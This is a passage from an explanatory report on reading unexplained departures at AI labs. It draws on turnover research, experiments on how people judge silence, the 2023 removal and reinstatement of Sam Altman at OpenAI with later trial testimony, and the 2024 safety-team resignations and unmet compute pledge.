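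*Employee Turnover and Firm Performance* (Li, Lourie and colleagues, 2022) also used online profiles and found that higher turnover was followed by lower profits and slower sales growth in the next quarter. The link was stronger at small and young companies and disappeared when turnover was very low, so a few exits are not a sign of trouble.

The two teams differ on why this happens. Agrawal and colleagues think employees leave because they foresee rising costs, a view based partly on their result being stronger at companies where staff are cheap to replace. Li and colleagues found a stronger link where workers were scarce and the company was trying to fill the empty posts, which suggests that the departures themselves do damage. Both explanations could be true, but neither requires employees to have seen anything unsafe.

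*Meta-Analytic Review of Employee Turnover as a Predictor of Firm Performance* pooled 48 samples of organisations and found that turnover correlated more strongly with measures of quality and safety (−0.12) than with profits (−0.03). Even the stronger correlation accounts for only about 1.4% of the variation between organisations, and safety in that research means things like workplace accidents, not the testing of AI models.

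### Risk officers and others who guard quality

The closest match to the head of safety at an AI lab would be a chief risk officer, a head of compliance or a safety director in a dangerous industry. Few large studies follow what happens after such people leave. The nearest substitutes are studies of the people who check a company's accounts.

*Accounting staff turnover may lead to future financial reporting problems* (Richter, 2026) describes a study by researchers at the University at Buffalo and DePauw University, who tracked accounting staff at more than 1,600 companies between 2008 and 2021. Companies that kept replacing their accountants were more likely to publish false figures, file late or delay their earnings announcements. The connection was strongest where the accounts were complex and qualified people were hard to find. AI safety work is also complex, and qualified people are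 hard to find there too. The companies were filling the empty posts, but often with less experienced people, so replacing someone who leaves a lab may not prevent later trouble.

Directors on audit committees, who oversee the accounts, show a similar pattern. *More than solely reactive*, by Liu, Huang and Huang, compared companies that later had to correct their accounts with companies that did not, between 2004 and 2020. At the companies that had to correct their accounts, audit committee directors left more often even before the false reporting began. They may have sensed what was coming, or weaker oversight after they left may have let it happen.

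Silicon Valley Bank is the best-known case involving a risk officer. Its chief risk officer, Laura Izurieta, stepped down in April 2022 under a separation agreement, and her successor did not start until late December. The bank's filing did not explain her exit, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SVB Had No Chief Risk Officer for Months* (2023). The bank failed in March 2023. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that lawyers preparing shareholder lawsuits were interested in the vacancy, and one found it more notable because the board's risk committee had met so often.

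The Federal Reserve later found that the bank had failed its own tests of whether it could meet withdrawals, and had changed its assumptions in ways that made its risks look smaller. These findings make the eight-month vacancy look serious, but they do not explain why Izurieta left. Outsiders in 2022 could have worried about the empty post without knowing why it was empty.

An exit can also be a response to danger a board has already noticed. *CEO Turnover in Large Banks* (Srivastav, Keasey and Mollah, 2017) found that large banks were more likely to force out their chief executives when they were more exposed to tail risk, meaning a small chance of a very large loss. A forced exit at such a bank is evidence that it was taking dangerous risks, but also that its board was willing to act on them, so the risks may well fall afterwards.

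Most gatekeepers probably leave for more ordinary reasons. *Short tenure of external hires driving turnover among Fortune 500 general counsel*, by the recruitment firm Russell Reynolds Associates, covers 78 chief lawyers whom large American companies had hired from outside and who left within five years. The main reasons were cultural mismatch (35%) and a better offer elsewhere (29%). But the firm counts a loss of trust between the lawyer and the chief executive as cultural mismatch, and that loss could easily begin when the lawyer says no.

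### Remembering only the disasters

Stories like Silicon Valley Bank's are easy to recall because the bank failed. *Quitters* (Donnelly, 2022) makes this objection about markets in general. People remember the chief executive who resigned from Enron and the finance chief who left Lehman Brothers shortly before it collapsed, but nobody keeps a list of the departures that were not followed by trouble.

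*CFO and Auditor Departures Near Restatements* (Audit Analytics, 2011) reports that about 37% of companies that corrected their published accounts lost a finance chief or auditor in the same period, compared with about 24% of all companies in a given year. Anyone who looks back at companies that corrected their accounts will therefore find a departure that seems suspicious in more than a third of them.

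The link looks much weaker if we start from the departures. Suppose that 100 out of 2,000 companies correct their accounts in a year. Then 37 of those 100 lose a finance chief or auditor, as do 480 of all 2,000. Only 37 of the 480, about 8%, also correct their accounts, and the other 443 departures are forgotten. Even 8% overstates how well a departure warns of a correction, because some of these people left after the company had found the errors.

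The objection is therefore right that famous cases make departures look far more ominous than they are, but departures can still carry some information. Fahlenbrach and colleagues started from every departure in their sample, including the forgotten ones, and found that surprise exits slightly raised the risk of trouble. The objection applies more strongly to the study of audit committee directors, because that study began with companies already known to have published false accounts.

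### The nine signs at a private lab

An outsider could observe most of the Push-out Score's signs at a private AI lab, but several would mean little there.

| Sign | Visible at a private lab? | What it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the announcement | Yes, though it may be a social media post or a leaked memo | Only whether the exit was forced |
| Language | Yes | Only whether the exit was forced |
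| Age | Usually, but many lab leaders are decades from retirement | Only whether the exit was forced |
| Notice | Usually | Only whether the exit was forced |
| Tenure | Yes, but the labs themselves are young | Only whether the exit was forced |
| Share price | No | Only whether the exit was forced |
| Official reason | Yes, if anyone gives one | Also whether safety was the cause |
| Circumstances | Partly, often through leaks | Also whether safety was the cause |
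| Succession | Usually | Also whether the safety work will continue |

Without a share price, an exit that the lab does not openly call a dismissal can score at most 8, and only if every other sign counts. A 38-year-old who leaves after two years in a post, with a week's notice and no stated reason, would score at least 4. All four of these features are common in an industry where people are young and change jobs quickly, so exechange's thresholds for large listed companies do not carry over to labs.

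Outsiders could learn more about safety conditions from two things the score leaves out: whether the person had objected to something specific before leaving, as many of the Chinese directors had, and how often the lab replaces people throughout its safety teams. Anyone can estimate this turnover from LinkedIn profiles, as the Buffalo researchers did for accountants. The estimate needs a comparison, such as turnover in the lab's other technical teams, because several people can leave a small team in the same month by chance.

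## How people judge silence in experiments

When a lab leader leaves without giving a reason, most outsiders react to the silence without working out a likelihood ratio. Economists and psychologists have run experiments on how people react to silence. In some, people were too generous towards someone who withheld information. In others, they thought better of a person who admitted something bad than of one who declined to answer.

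### Guessing what a silent player is hiding

Disclosure unraveling requires an audience that assumes the worst about silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested whether people do this in a simple game with a sender and a receiver. The sender has a piece of information and can reveal it or keep quiet, and wants the receiver to think the news is good. The receiver then tries to guess the information correctly.

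Suppose the information is a number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and the sender cannot lie about it. If receivers guess 2.5 whenever a sender is silent, senders with a 1 or a 2 do better to stay silent, and the rest do better to reveal their number. The average number among silent senders is then 1.5, so receivers are guessing one point too high. If they realised this, unraveling would continue until only senders with a 1 stayed silent.

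In the experiment, this process stopped partway. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. The researchers also asked both sides what they believed. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to respond, and those expectations were accurate on average. Receivers also acted in line with their stated beliefs. Many of them thought silence was better news than it was, so carelessness does not explain their mistakes.

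Participants made this mistake when they had no repeated feedback on their guesses. Outsiders seldom learn the true reason for a lab departure, so they also have few chances to correct their assumptions.

*Hiding a Flaw?* (Farina and Leccese, 2025) summarises earlier experiments that found the same pattern. When senders could disclose a single fact, they often hid bad news, and receivers stayed too optimistic about it. Farina and Leccese add that many real decisions depend on several facts. Judging a departure is one such decision, since a lab can truthfully announce that someone resigned without saying why. An outsider who is relieved to hear that nobody was fired may not notice that the lab has said nothing about safety.

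### Preferring the person who admits the worst

John, Barasz and Norton (2016) ran seven experiments that seem to show the opposite, reported in *Hiding personal information reveals the worst*. In one, which Leslie John described in an interview with the Harvard Gazette (2016), participants chose between two possible dates who had been asked intrusive questions. One had answered everything and admitted to very unattractive behaviour, such as frequently forgetting to tell partners about a sexually transmitted disease. The other had given equally bad answers to some questions and declined to answer the rest. The second person could not be worse than the first and might well be better, yet participants repeatedly preferred the first.

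Withholding information also hurt job applicants. According to Discover, 89% of participants would rather hire someone who admitted to getting an F than someone who declined to give their lowest grade. People acting as employers also preferred an applicant who admitted to using drugs over one who left the question blank. People deciding what to disclose about themselves did not foresee this reaction.

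Employers rated the silent applicant below someone with an F, even though there is no lower grade to hide. Unraveling alone would lead them to treat the silent applicant the same as someone with an F. John, Barasz and Norton attribute the extra penalty to a loss of trust. The penalty may be rational, because an employer may care more about whether an applicant is open than about an old exam.

The people whom participants judged harshly had chosen to hide the information. A former executive who has signed a non-disparagement agreement has much less choice, but observers who don't know about the agreement may still hold the silence against them.

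These results are also in some doubt. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024) reports attempts to repeat 26 experiments that the journal PNAS published between 2015 and 2018. All had recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Only 14 of the 26 attempts succeeded, meaning that the new experiment found a statistically significant effect in the original direction. One of the 26 was an experiment from *Hiding personal information reveals the worst*, and FORRT's catalogue of replications records that attempt as a failure.

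The new experiment had 1,224 participants, compared with 142 in the original, so a small sample is unlikely to explain its failure to replicate the result. Across the 12 failed replications, the average effect was about 3% of its original size. But Holzmeister and colleagues tested only one finding from each paper and warn that the outcome may not apply to the paper's other results. People may therefore still punish hiding, but an outsider should not rely on a figure as high as 89%.

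### Refusing to answer an accusation

An unexplained departure from an AI lab often comes with an accusation, such as that the lab pushed the person out for raising safety concerns. *Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007) compared three responses to an accusation: apologising, denying it and refusing to say whether it was true.

In their first study, 102 graduate business students in the United States watched a filmed interview with an applicant for a senior tax accounting job. Near the end, the recruiter mentioned reports that she had filed an incorrect tax return in her previous job. Some students heard that she had done it deliberately to understate a client's income, and others heard that she had not known the tax rules well enough. The applicant then apologised, blamed office politics for a false story, or said the details should stay between her and her former employer.

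The second study is closer to a dispute at a lab. In it, 241 undergraduates in Singapore watched staged television news clips about Jack Whitfield, the fictional chief executive of a technology company. Whitfield asked employees to take a 10% pay cut and promised to give up preferred stock worth about 10% of his own pay. A newspaper article dated about a month later quoted anonymous insiders who alleged that he had received the stock. The two versions of the story differed in whether he had known all along that the company could not take the stock back. When Whitfield refused to comment, he cited legal issues and confidentiality.

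The students then rated the accused person's integrity, with higher scores meaning more trust.

| Accusation | Apology | Denial | Refusal to comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant was dishonest | 2.22 | 4.41 | 3.57 |
| Applicant was incompetent | 4.98 | 4.21 | 4.17 |
| Chief executive was dishonest | 2.27 | 2.81 | 2.49 |
| Chief executive was incompetent | 4.70 | 3.99 | 3.60 |

Refusing to comment was never the best response. Denial worked best against an accusation of dishonesty, and apology against one of incompetence. Ferrin and colleagues attribute this to how people interpret bad behaviour. Most of us assume that an honest person would never falsify a tax return, so we take a confession as proof of dishonesty. But we expect competent people to make occasional mistakes, so an apology can persuade us that the mistake won't happen again.

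Research suggests that people believe a claim as soon as they understand it and reject it only later, if they have a reason to. A refusal to comment gives them no such reason. In a pilot study with 36 other students, the accusation of dishonesty cut the applicant's integrity score from 4.93 to 2.93 before she had responded. In the main study, where she refused to comment, her score was 3.57. The comparison is rough because the two groups of students differed, but it suggests that the accusation lowered her score and that silence mostly failed to restore it.

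Some of the differences in the table are weakly supported. Each group in the first study had only 16 to 18 students. In the second, the gap between denial and refusal after an accusation of dishonesty could easily be due to chance. In the clearest result for the chief executive, refusing to comment on an accusation of incompetence scored 1.1 points lower than apologising, with a margin of error of about 0.55.

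Students on the whole rated Whitfield's refusal as slightly more legitimate than not, but they remained suspicious of him despite his legal excuse. Readers may likewise remain suspicious of a lab that says it cannot discuss personnel matters, even if they accept that the rule exists.

### Why people are lenient in some experiments and harsh in others

The two sets of psychological experiments partly conflict. John, Barasz and Norton found that people preferred someone who confessed to someone who stayed silent, but in the other set, students gave a silent applicant a much higher integrity score than one who confessed to falsifying a tax return. This may be because an accountant who admits to fraud has admitted to a fault that should disqualify her, whereas a bad grade or a gap in knowledge is easier to forgive. But when the accusation was dishonesty, students were hardly more willing to hire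 the applicant who stayed silent than the one who confessed (3.29 against 3.06).

It is harder to explain why receivers in the game were so generous. People may overlook missing information until someone points it out. *Mind The (Information) Gap*, which covers six marketing experiments, gives this some support, because consumers failed to distinguish information that a marketer had deliberately withheld from information that was missing for another reason. But consumers drew generous conclusions even when they noticed that the marketer had withheld something on purpose. Receivers in the game also knew that the sender had told them nothing, so noticing a silence is evidently not enough to make people judge it harshly.

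A direct question may explain the difference. The unpopular job applicants had refused to answer one, and Whitfield had refused to answer an accusation, whereas a marketer who leaves something off a label has not visibly refused anyone. People may also hold individuals to a different standard from companies. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Business School studies* (2015) contrasts two studies in which withholding information did more harm to individuals than to businesses. The experiments differ in too many ways for us to tell which of these explanations is right, and more than one could be.

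### When a reporter asks and the lab declines

When a lab announces a departure without giving a reason, it has only left out information, as a product label might. Press coverage can turn that omission into a refusal. For example, a reporter might ask whether the lab fired its head of safety for objecting to a release, and the article might print both the question and the lab's refusal to comment. Readers are then in much the same position as the students who read about Whitfield.

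If people react to labs as they did in these experiments, they will tend to be too suspicious of unexplained departures that make headlines and not suspicious enough of those that don't. The exit of a famous chief scientist would draw weeks of speculation. Few people would ask why four little-known employees had left the team that tests models for dangerous abilities, though their departures could easily reveal more about safety conditions at the lab.

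A flat denial would probably reassure readers more than "no comment", but it isn't necessarily better evidence, because a guilty executive can issue the same denial as an innocent one. The students who read about Whitfield couldn't know whether the accusation was true, so their ratings measure how persuasive each response was. A denial is stronger evidence when the lab would face serious penalties for lying, for example in a sworn statement or a regulatory filing.

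These reactions could be stronger or weaker in a real case. The participants were students or people recruited online, who judged strangers and had little or nothing to lose by being wrong. Investors and regulators have more reason to think carefully, and they already know something about the lab's record. The experiments also measured trust in a person or guesses about a hidden fact. No participant judged whether an organisation was safe, and a lab can lose the public's trust without becoming more dangerous.

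Experience may not correct these mistakes, because outsiders are more likely to learn the cause of an exit when it is alarming. In an invented example, 20 of 100 unexplained exits have an alarming cause and 80 have a harmless one. Reporters and courts eventually uncover the cause in 80% of the alarming cases but only 10% of the harmless ones, which few people investigate. The known cases are then 16 alarming exits and 8 harmless ones. Someone who learned only from these would conclude that two-thirds of unexplained exits are alarming, when the true share is one-fifth.

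## The removal of Sam Altman in November 2023

Sam Altman's dismissal is a rare case in which outsiders can check their guesses about why a lab leader left. OpenAI's board removed him as chief executive on 17 November 2023 with a one-sentence explanation, and people spent the next few weeks guessing at the reasons. Much of the story has since become public, a good deal of it through sworn testimony.

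### Five days in November

OpenAI (2023) announced that the board had concluded, after a review, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this hindered its work. The board also said it had lost confidence in him, which made clear that he had been forced out. But the announcement gave no example of what he had concealed. The press soon described the accusation more bluntly, as in Data Center Dynamics' *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI, CEO accused of lying to the board*.

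A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI at the time, and four of its directors decided to remove Altman: Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chairman, and he resigned within hours.

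Murati began working to bring Altman back, and on Sunday 19 November the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, then offered Altman and Brockman jobs. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. By 22 November Altman was chief executive again, with a new board made up of D'Angelo, the technology executive Bret Taylor and the economist Lawrence Summers.

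OpenAI had no share price, but investors could react by trading Microsoft's shares. *Satya Nadella added $63 billion in market value for Microsoft* (Jones, 2023) reports that these fell nearly 2% within minutes of the announcement, from $373 to $367. With 7.43 billion shares, Microsoft lost about $45 billion in market value, more than half of OpenAI's $86 billion valuation in a planned share sale. By midday on Monday, after Microsoft had hired Altman, its shares had reached a record $378. Nothing about safety at OpenAI had become clearer over the weekend. Investors were mainly estimating whether Microsoft would keep access to Altman and his staff.

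### What outsiders guessed

One theory about the removal was that OpenAI had discovered something dangerous. On 22 November Reuters reported that staff had warned the board about a project called Q* shortly before it dismissed Altman. The system could reportedly do mathematics at the level of a schoolchild, which some researchers saw as a step towards much more capable AI.

Many people suspected a broader dispute over safety. Staff had been divided for years over how quickly to release products, and the board's statement had stressed OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity. Soon after he took over, Shear denied that the board had removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. But he had not been at the company when the directors made their decision, so he was relying on what they had told him. The Reuters report came out after his denial, and the story spread anyway.

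Others suspected financial misconduct, since a board might write "not consistently candid" after reading an auditor's report. Altman had been seeking billions of dollars from Middle Eastern funds for a chip company. But within days, reporters obtained an internal OpenAI memo that ruled out "malfeasance".

The remaining theory was a power struggle. Altman had reduced Sutskever's role in October, and three directors had left the board earlier in the year, so removing him took fewer votes.

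These theories are compatible. Directors can vote the same way for different reasons, and an executive can lie about safety to win a power struggle. A betting market on whether the dismissal "was about safety" would still be hard to settle.

### The review that cleared Altman to stay

The new board's first task was to investigate the old board's actions. OpenAI (2023) announced in December that Taylor and Summers had chosen the law firm WilmerHale to conduct the investigation. The lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people.

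OpenAI published a summary of the lawyers' findings in March 2024. They blamed a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board. They found that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of AI development, OpenAI's finances, or its statements to investors, partners and customers. They also found that the directors had acted hastily, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond. They concluded that the board had been entitled to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

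That last phrase is weaker than it may sound, because a board can reasonably dismiss a chief executive for conduct that does not require dismissal. The lawyers also concluded that the 17 November announcement accurately described the board's reasons, though this does not establish whether the board's accusation was fair.

The summary's reliability is hard to judge. Taylor and Summers owed their seats to the deal that brought Altman back, although Sutskever later testified that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence. The evidence behind the findings has never been made public. According to OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024), the lawyers submitted a report that OpenAI did not publish. The New Yorker later found that no written report had been released, although many employees and executives had expected one. Altman recalled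 that new directors heard the details in oral briefings, but someone involved disputed this.

Some outsiders were better at predicting who would win than at explaining the dismissal. The forum post *An OA update*, written as the review ended, gave an 85% chance that Altman would still be chief executive on 1 June 2024, a 60% chance that he would rejoin the board, and an 85% chance that the full report would stay unreleased. It also gave a 90% chance that Sutskever would leave or lose influence by the end of the year, and a 75% chance that Murati would. All five predictions came true. The average squared gap between the forecasts and 100% was 0.06, compared with 0.25 for someone who answered 50% every time. The predictions count for less than five independent successes because each outcome became more likely once Altman had won. But they show that outsiders can sometimes judge who holds power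 at a lab without knowing what caused a dispute.

### What the directors had seen

Toner gave her first detailed public account in May 2024. She said Altman had withheld information from the board, including about the release of ChatGPT and his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund. She also accused him of giving the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Two executives had complained to the directors of "psychological abuse" and supplied screenshots to support their claim that he lied and manipulated people.

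More details of the quarrel appeared in 2025, when the reporter Keach Hagey published an excerpt from a book about OpenAI, which *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises. Much of the supporting evidence turned out to be in a 52-page memo by Sutskever. Lawyers for Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and was suing it for abandoning its charitable mission, questioned Sutskever under oath on 1 October 2025.

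The published parts of the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* show how the board built its case. The independent directors had asked Sutskever for screenshots to support his claims. His memo opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he expected that if Altman learned of the directors' discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear".

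Most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo came from Murati. One section of the memo alleged that Altman had lied to her about what Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive, thought about the deployment safety board, an internal group that reviewed new models before release, in connection with GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever had not asked Kwon about it, and he told OpenAI's lawyer that he did not know whether the model had gone through the board. He had also repeated a claim about why Altman left an earlier job, which Murati had heard from another executive, without checking it with that executive. He said it "didn't occur to" him to speak to the people he named.

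These admissions weaken the memo a good deal as evidence. The directors, including Toner, relied on the memo, so her account and Sutskever's partly trace back to Murati's screenshots. An outsider who counted the two accounts as separate confirmations would be overconfident.

In April 2026 the New Yorker published a 16,000-word investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, with a headline about whether Altman could be trusted. *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026) is a discussion of the article. The reporters described a dossier of about 70 pages that Sutskever and others had compiled at the board's request. According to the dossier, Altman had misrepresented facts to executives and directors, particularly about safety. It is unclear how the dossier relates to the 52-page memo, but the two plainly overlap, so the article mainly adds detail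 rather than independent support.

### Testimony in Musk v. Altman

The trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. Murati's video deposition provided a first-hand account, which Sutskever's memo had lacked. According to *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the deployment safety board. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no". She also agreed that he had undermined her and set executives against one another.

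This appears to be the GPT-4 Turbo incident in Sutskever's memo. TokenFeed's *The CEO of the AI safety company allegedly lied about AI safety* adds that Murati checked with Kwon and then made sure the model went through the safety board anyway. TokenFeed is a minor site, and this detail needs better support. If it is right, Altman's statement was false but the model still got its review. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review.

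Journalists sometimes confuse this incident with another. CryptoRank reported that the use of GPT-4 in India was one of the board's "red flags". Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified that the model posed no major risk but that the company needed safety processes that staff would reliably follow.

Murati now runs a competing AI company, Thinking Machines Lab, so she has some reason to damage Altman. But she had also worked to bring him back and still defended that decision after the trial. *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (凤凰网科技, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that she said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart without his return. Her testimony that Altman had misled her is therefore more credible than it would be from someone who had always opposed him. Sutskever's testimony also went against his interests in one respect, since he still held a financial stake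 in OpenAI and believed the company was probably paying his legal fees.

The former directors gave broader reasons. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" and described a pattern involving Altman's honesty, his candour and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). McCauley said the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Part of her concern was that the stakes for AI safety would rise while the board's ability to oversee the company was already in doubt.

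Altman rejected all this, testifying that he was an honest and trustworthy businessman. He called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal" that took him completely by surprise. According to Quartz (2026), he complained that the board gave little justification beyond saying he had been less than forthcoming. That fits the review's finding that the directors gave him no chance to answer their concerns.

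The jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge then dismissed the case, according to *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026). The jury therefore did not decide who was right. Even a verdict on the merits might not have explained Altman's removal, because the suit concerned an alleged breach of charitable trust, and the judge had told the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety of AI" (quoted in Local News Matters' *Musk v. Altman*).

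### How the early theories held up

| Early theory | What came out later | How well it did |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous breakthrough | The review ruled out product safety and the pace of development. The former directors complained mainly of dishonesty and resistance to oversight | No support |
| A dispute over safety | The review found no concern about product safety, but Toner and Murati both accused Altman of giving false information about safety processes | Partly right |
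| Financial misconduct | The review ruled out concerns about OpenAI's finances. Toner complained that Altman had not told the board he owned the startup fund | Wrong about fraud, with some truth about undisclosed interests |
| A power struggle | Sutskever had waited for a board on which Altman's friends were not a majority | Right about the timing, but incomplete |
| The board meant what it said | The review found the announcement accurate, and four former colleagues questioned Altman's honesty under oath | Right about the board's reason, though no court has ruled on the accusation |

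The theory that the board removed Altman over Q* should have looked doubtful even in November 2023. A board that believed its company had made a dangerous discovery would have had an urgent reason to tell the new chief executive, Emmett Shear, but he denied that a specific safety dispute was involved.

The financial theory is harder to dismiss entirely. At the trial, Musk's lawyers raised OpenAI's dealings with companies in which Altman had a stake, including the chip company Cerebras and the fusion company Helion, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. The Mendocino Voice reported that Altman testified he had fully disclosed his conflicts and stayed out of decisions where appropriate. His testimony directly contradicts Toner's complaint only if it also covered the startup fund in 2023. A director could object to a conflict of interest without suspecting theft, and nothing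 made public suggests that the board suspected it.

Plenty of evidence points to a power struggle. Republic World's *OpenAI showdown*, using a Reuters report, summarised Sutskever's testimony as saying that he had spent a year gathering evidence against Altman. His deposition suggests something less organised. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but he said "planning" was the wrong word because removal had not seemed possible, and he wrote the memo after the directors asked for it.

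Toner's seat was also in dispute. In October 2023 she had published an article that, as Sutskever remembered it, criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Sutskever discussed her removal with Altman and at one point supported it. McCauley testified that Altman then misled another director by saying that McCauley wanted Toner gone. If so, Altman told one of the lies that the directors held against him as part of a contest for control of the board, and it makes little sense to treat power and dishonesty as competing explanations for his removal.

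On the weekend after the dismissal, the directors discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, with Anthropic's leaders taking charge. Sutskever opposed the idea. He recalled that Toner supported it most, but he did not know which side had proposed it. The talks ended almost immediately. They help explain why Altman's allies spoke of a coup, but because they began after the board had fired him, they do not show why it did so.

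### Honesty about safety

Claims that Altman's removal was about safety and that it was not can both be true, because "about safety" has two meanings here. One is that the directors thought a product was dangerous. The WilmerHale lawyers found that they did not, and none of the testimony contradicts this. Toner's account and Murati's testimony support the other meaning, that the directors no longer trusted what Altman said about how OpenAI checked its products.

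Suppose a factory manager tells the owners that an inspector has approved a boiler when the inspector has not. Even if the boiler is sound, the owners could dismiss the manager for lying and truthfully say that they had no concerns about the boiler. An outsider who heard only that statement would miss something important about how the factory is run.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour as an expert witness, made a similar argument at the trial. He testified that if Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely said that none was needed, a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. The jury never decided whether Altman had done this, but the principle is reasonable. Directors who meet a few times a year cannot test models themselves, so safety reviews offer them little protection if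 they cannot believe what the chief executive says about those reviews.

The published parts of Sutskever's deposition cover several episodes from his memo, but only the one about GPT-4 Turbo concerns a safety process. The others involve rivalry between executives, conflicting promises over who would run research, and alleged retaliation against Murati for criticising Altman. A board at an ordinary software company might dismiss a chief executive over these complaints, so it would still be wrong to call the dismissal a disguised safety decision. The safety allegations probably made the dishonesty seem more serious, but we cannot tell whether the directors would have acted without them.

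None of this shows whether safety conditions got worse. Outsiders who approved of the dismissal on safety grounds had to reverse their reasoning five days later, when the directors who had challenged Altman lost. Campbell testified that the replacement directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience". She also said that OpenAI later disbanded two of its safety teams, including hers. But the new board also created an anonymous whistleblower hotline and strengthened the conflict-of-interest policy.

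Altman's reinstatement may have been the most useful evidence about safety, and outsiders could interpret it without inside information. OpenAI had presented its nonprofit board as a safeguard against commercial pressure, and the board's main power was to dismiss the chief executive. When the board dismissed Altman, nearly all the staff and the largest investor sided with him, and he was reinstated within a week. Outsiders could reasonably conclude that the safeguard was weaker than OpenAI had suggested.

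How much weaker depends on why the board failed. Sutskever testified that the process was rushed because the directors were inexperienced, and a better-prepared board might have kept the staff's support. But employees also had money at stake in the planned share sale and a standing offer of jobs at Microsoft. A competent board would have faced those pressures too.

### What a fuller statement would have changed

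On the first day, the directors could have written something like: "Mr Altman gave an executive false information about whether a model needed a safety review. He did not tell us about the release of ChatGPT or his ownership of our startup fund." Outsiders would then have had little reason to take up the Q* theory. They could also have checked the accusation about the review, unlike the general claim that Altman was "not consistently candid", because Kwon was still at the company and could have confirmed or denied what he had said.

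The effect on employees is less certain. Sutskever seriously misjudged them, expecting them not to feel strongly either way. Specific examples might have persuaded some of them to wait for an investigation before threatening to leave. But Sutskever had read all the evidence and still signed the letter supporting Altman's return because he feared that the company would be destroyed. Staff who shared that fear might have signed regardless of what the board told them.

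The directors also had good reasons to avoid details. A specific example would have pointed to Murati, the source of the screenshots, whom they had just made interim chief executive. Much of the memo was second-hand, and a false accusation of lying could have led to a defamation suit. Their vagueness may therefore have partly reflected an unfinished investigation. If they had first interviewed Kwon and the others in the memo, they could have published a stronger statement, and might have discovered that some of the claims were wrong.

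The directors could more safely have told the public what they were not alleging. They could have ruled out two theories on the first day by saying that the dismissal did not involve a dangerous discovery or missing money. But a denial that covered "safety" as a whole would have misled people into thinking that safety had nothing to do with the dismissal, as the summary of the review misled some readers. The directors would have had to be more specific, for instance by saying that they knew of no danger from any released model but no longer trusted what Altman told them about safety reviews.

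## The 2024 safety resignations at OpenAI and the contracts that kept people quiet

Ilya Sutskever never returned to work at OpenAI after Altman's reinstatement, but he did not formally leave until mid-May 2024. Jan Leike resigned the same week. They had co-led the Superalignment team, which OpenAI set up in July 2023 to research how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves. Leike wrote only "I resigned". Sutskever made no complaint in his farewell and wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build artificial general intelligence (AGI) that was "both safe and beneficial".

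Piper (2024), in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, reports that some people suspected OpenAI had forced the two out because of the attempt to remove Altman, while others suspected they were protesting against a secret and dangerous project. Former employees who might have known said nothing. After several days, Leike explained his departure. Fortune (2024) reported that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time and thought that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

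Leike therefore gave his own reasons for leaving. Sutskever's farewell message turned out to be a poor guide to what he thought of the company's leadership. Months earlier he had written the memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying, but his farewell gave no hint of it, and outsiders did not see the memo until much later. He may still have meant what he wrote about AGI in the farewell, since most of the memo was not about safety.

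### The promised computing power

Leike also complained that his team had struggled to get computing power, or compute, a claim outsiders could at least partly check. When OpenAI announced the team, it promised the team's work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never received close to that much, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work. OpenAI's leaders also routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets.

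The pledge was vague enough to make a breach hard to prove. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the rest in the fourth. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the team had received about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. If that figure uses the same baseline as the pledge, OpenAI was far behind 5% a year but still within the slowest of the three readings, which would have required OpenAI to provide at least 14% in the final year. Instead, it disbanded the team after about ten months and moved the remaining staff, who had numbered about 25, to other parts of the company.

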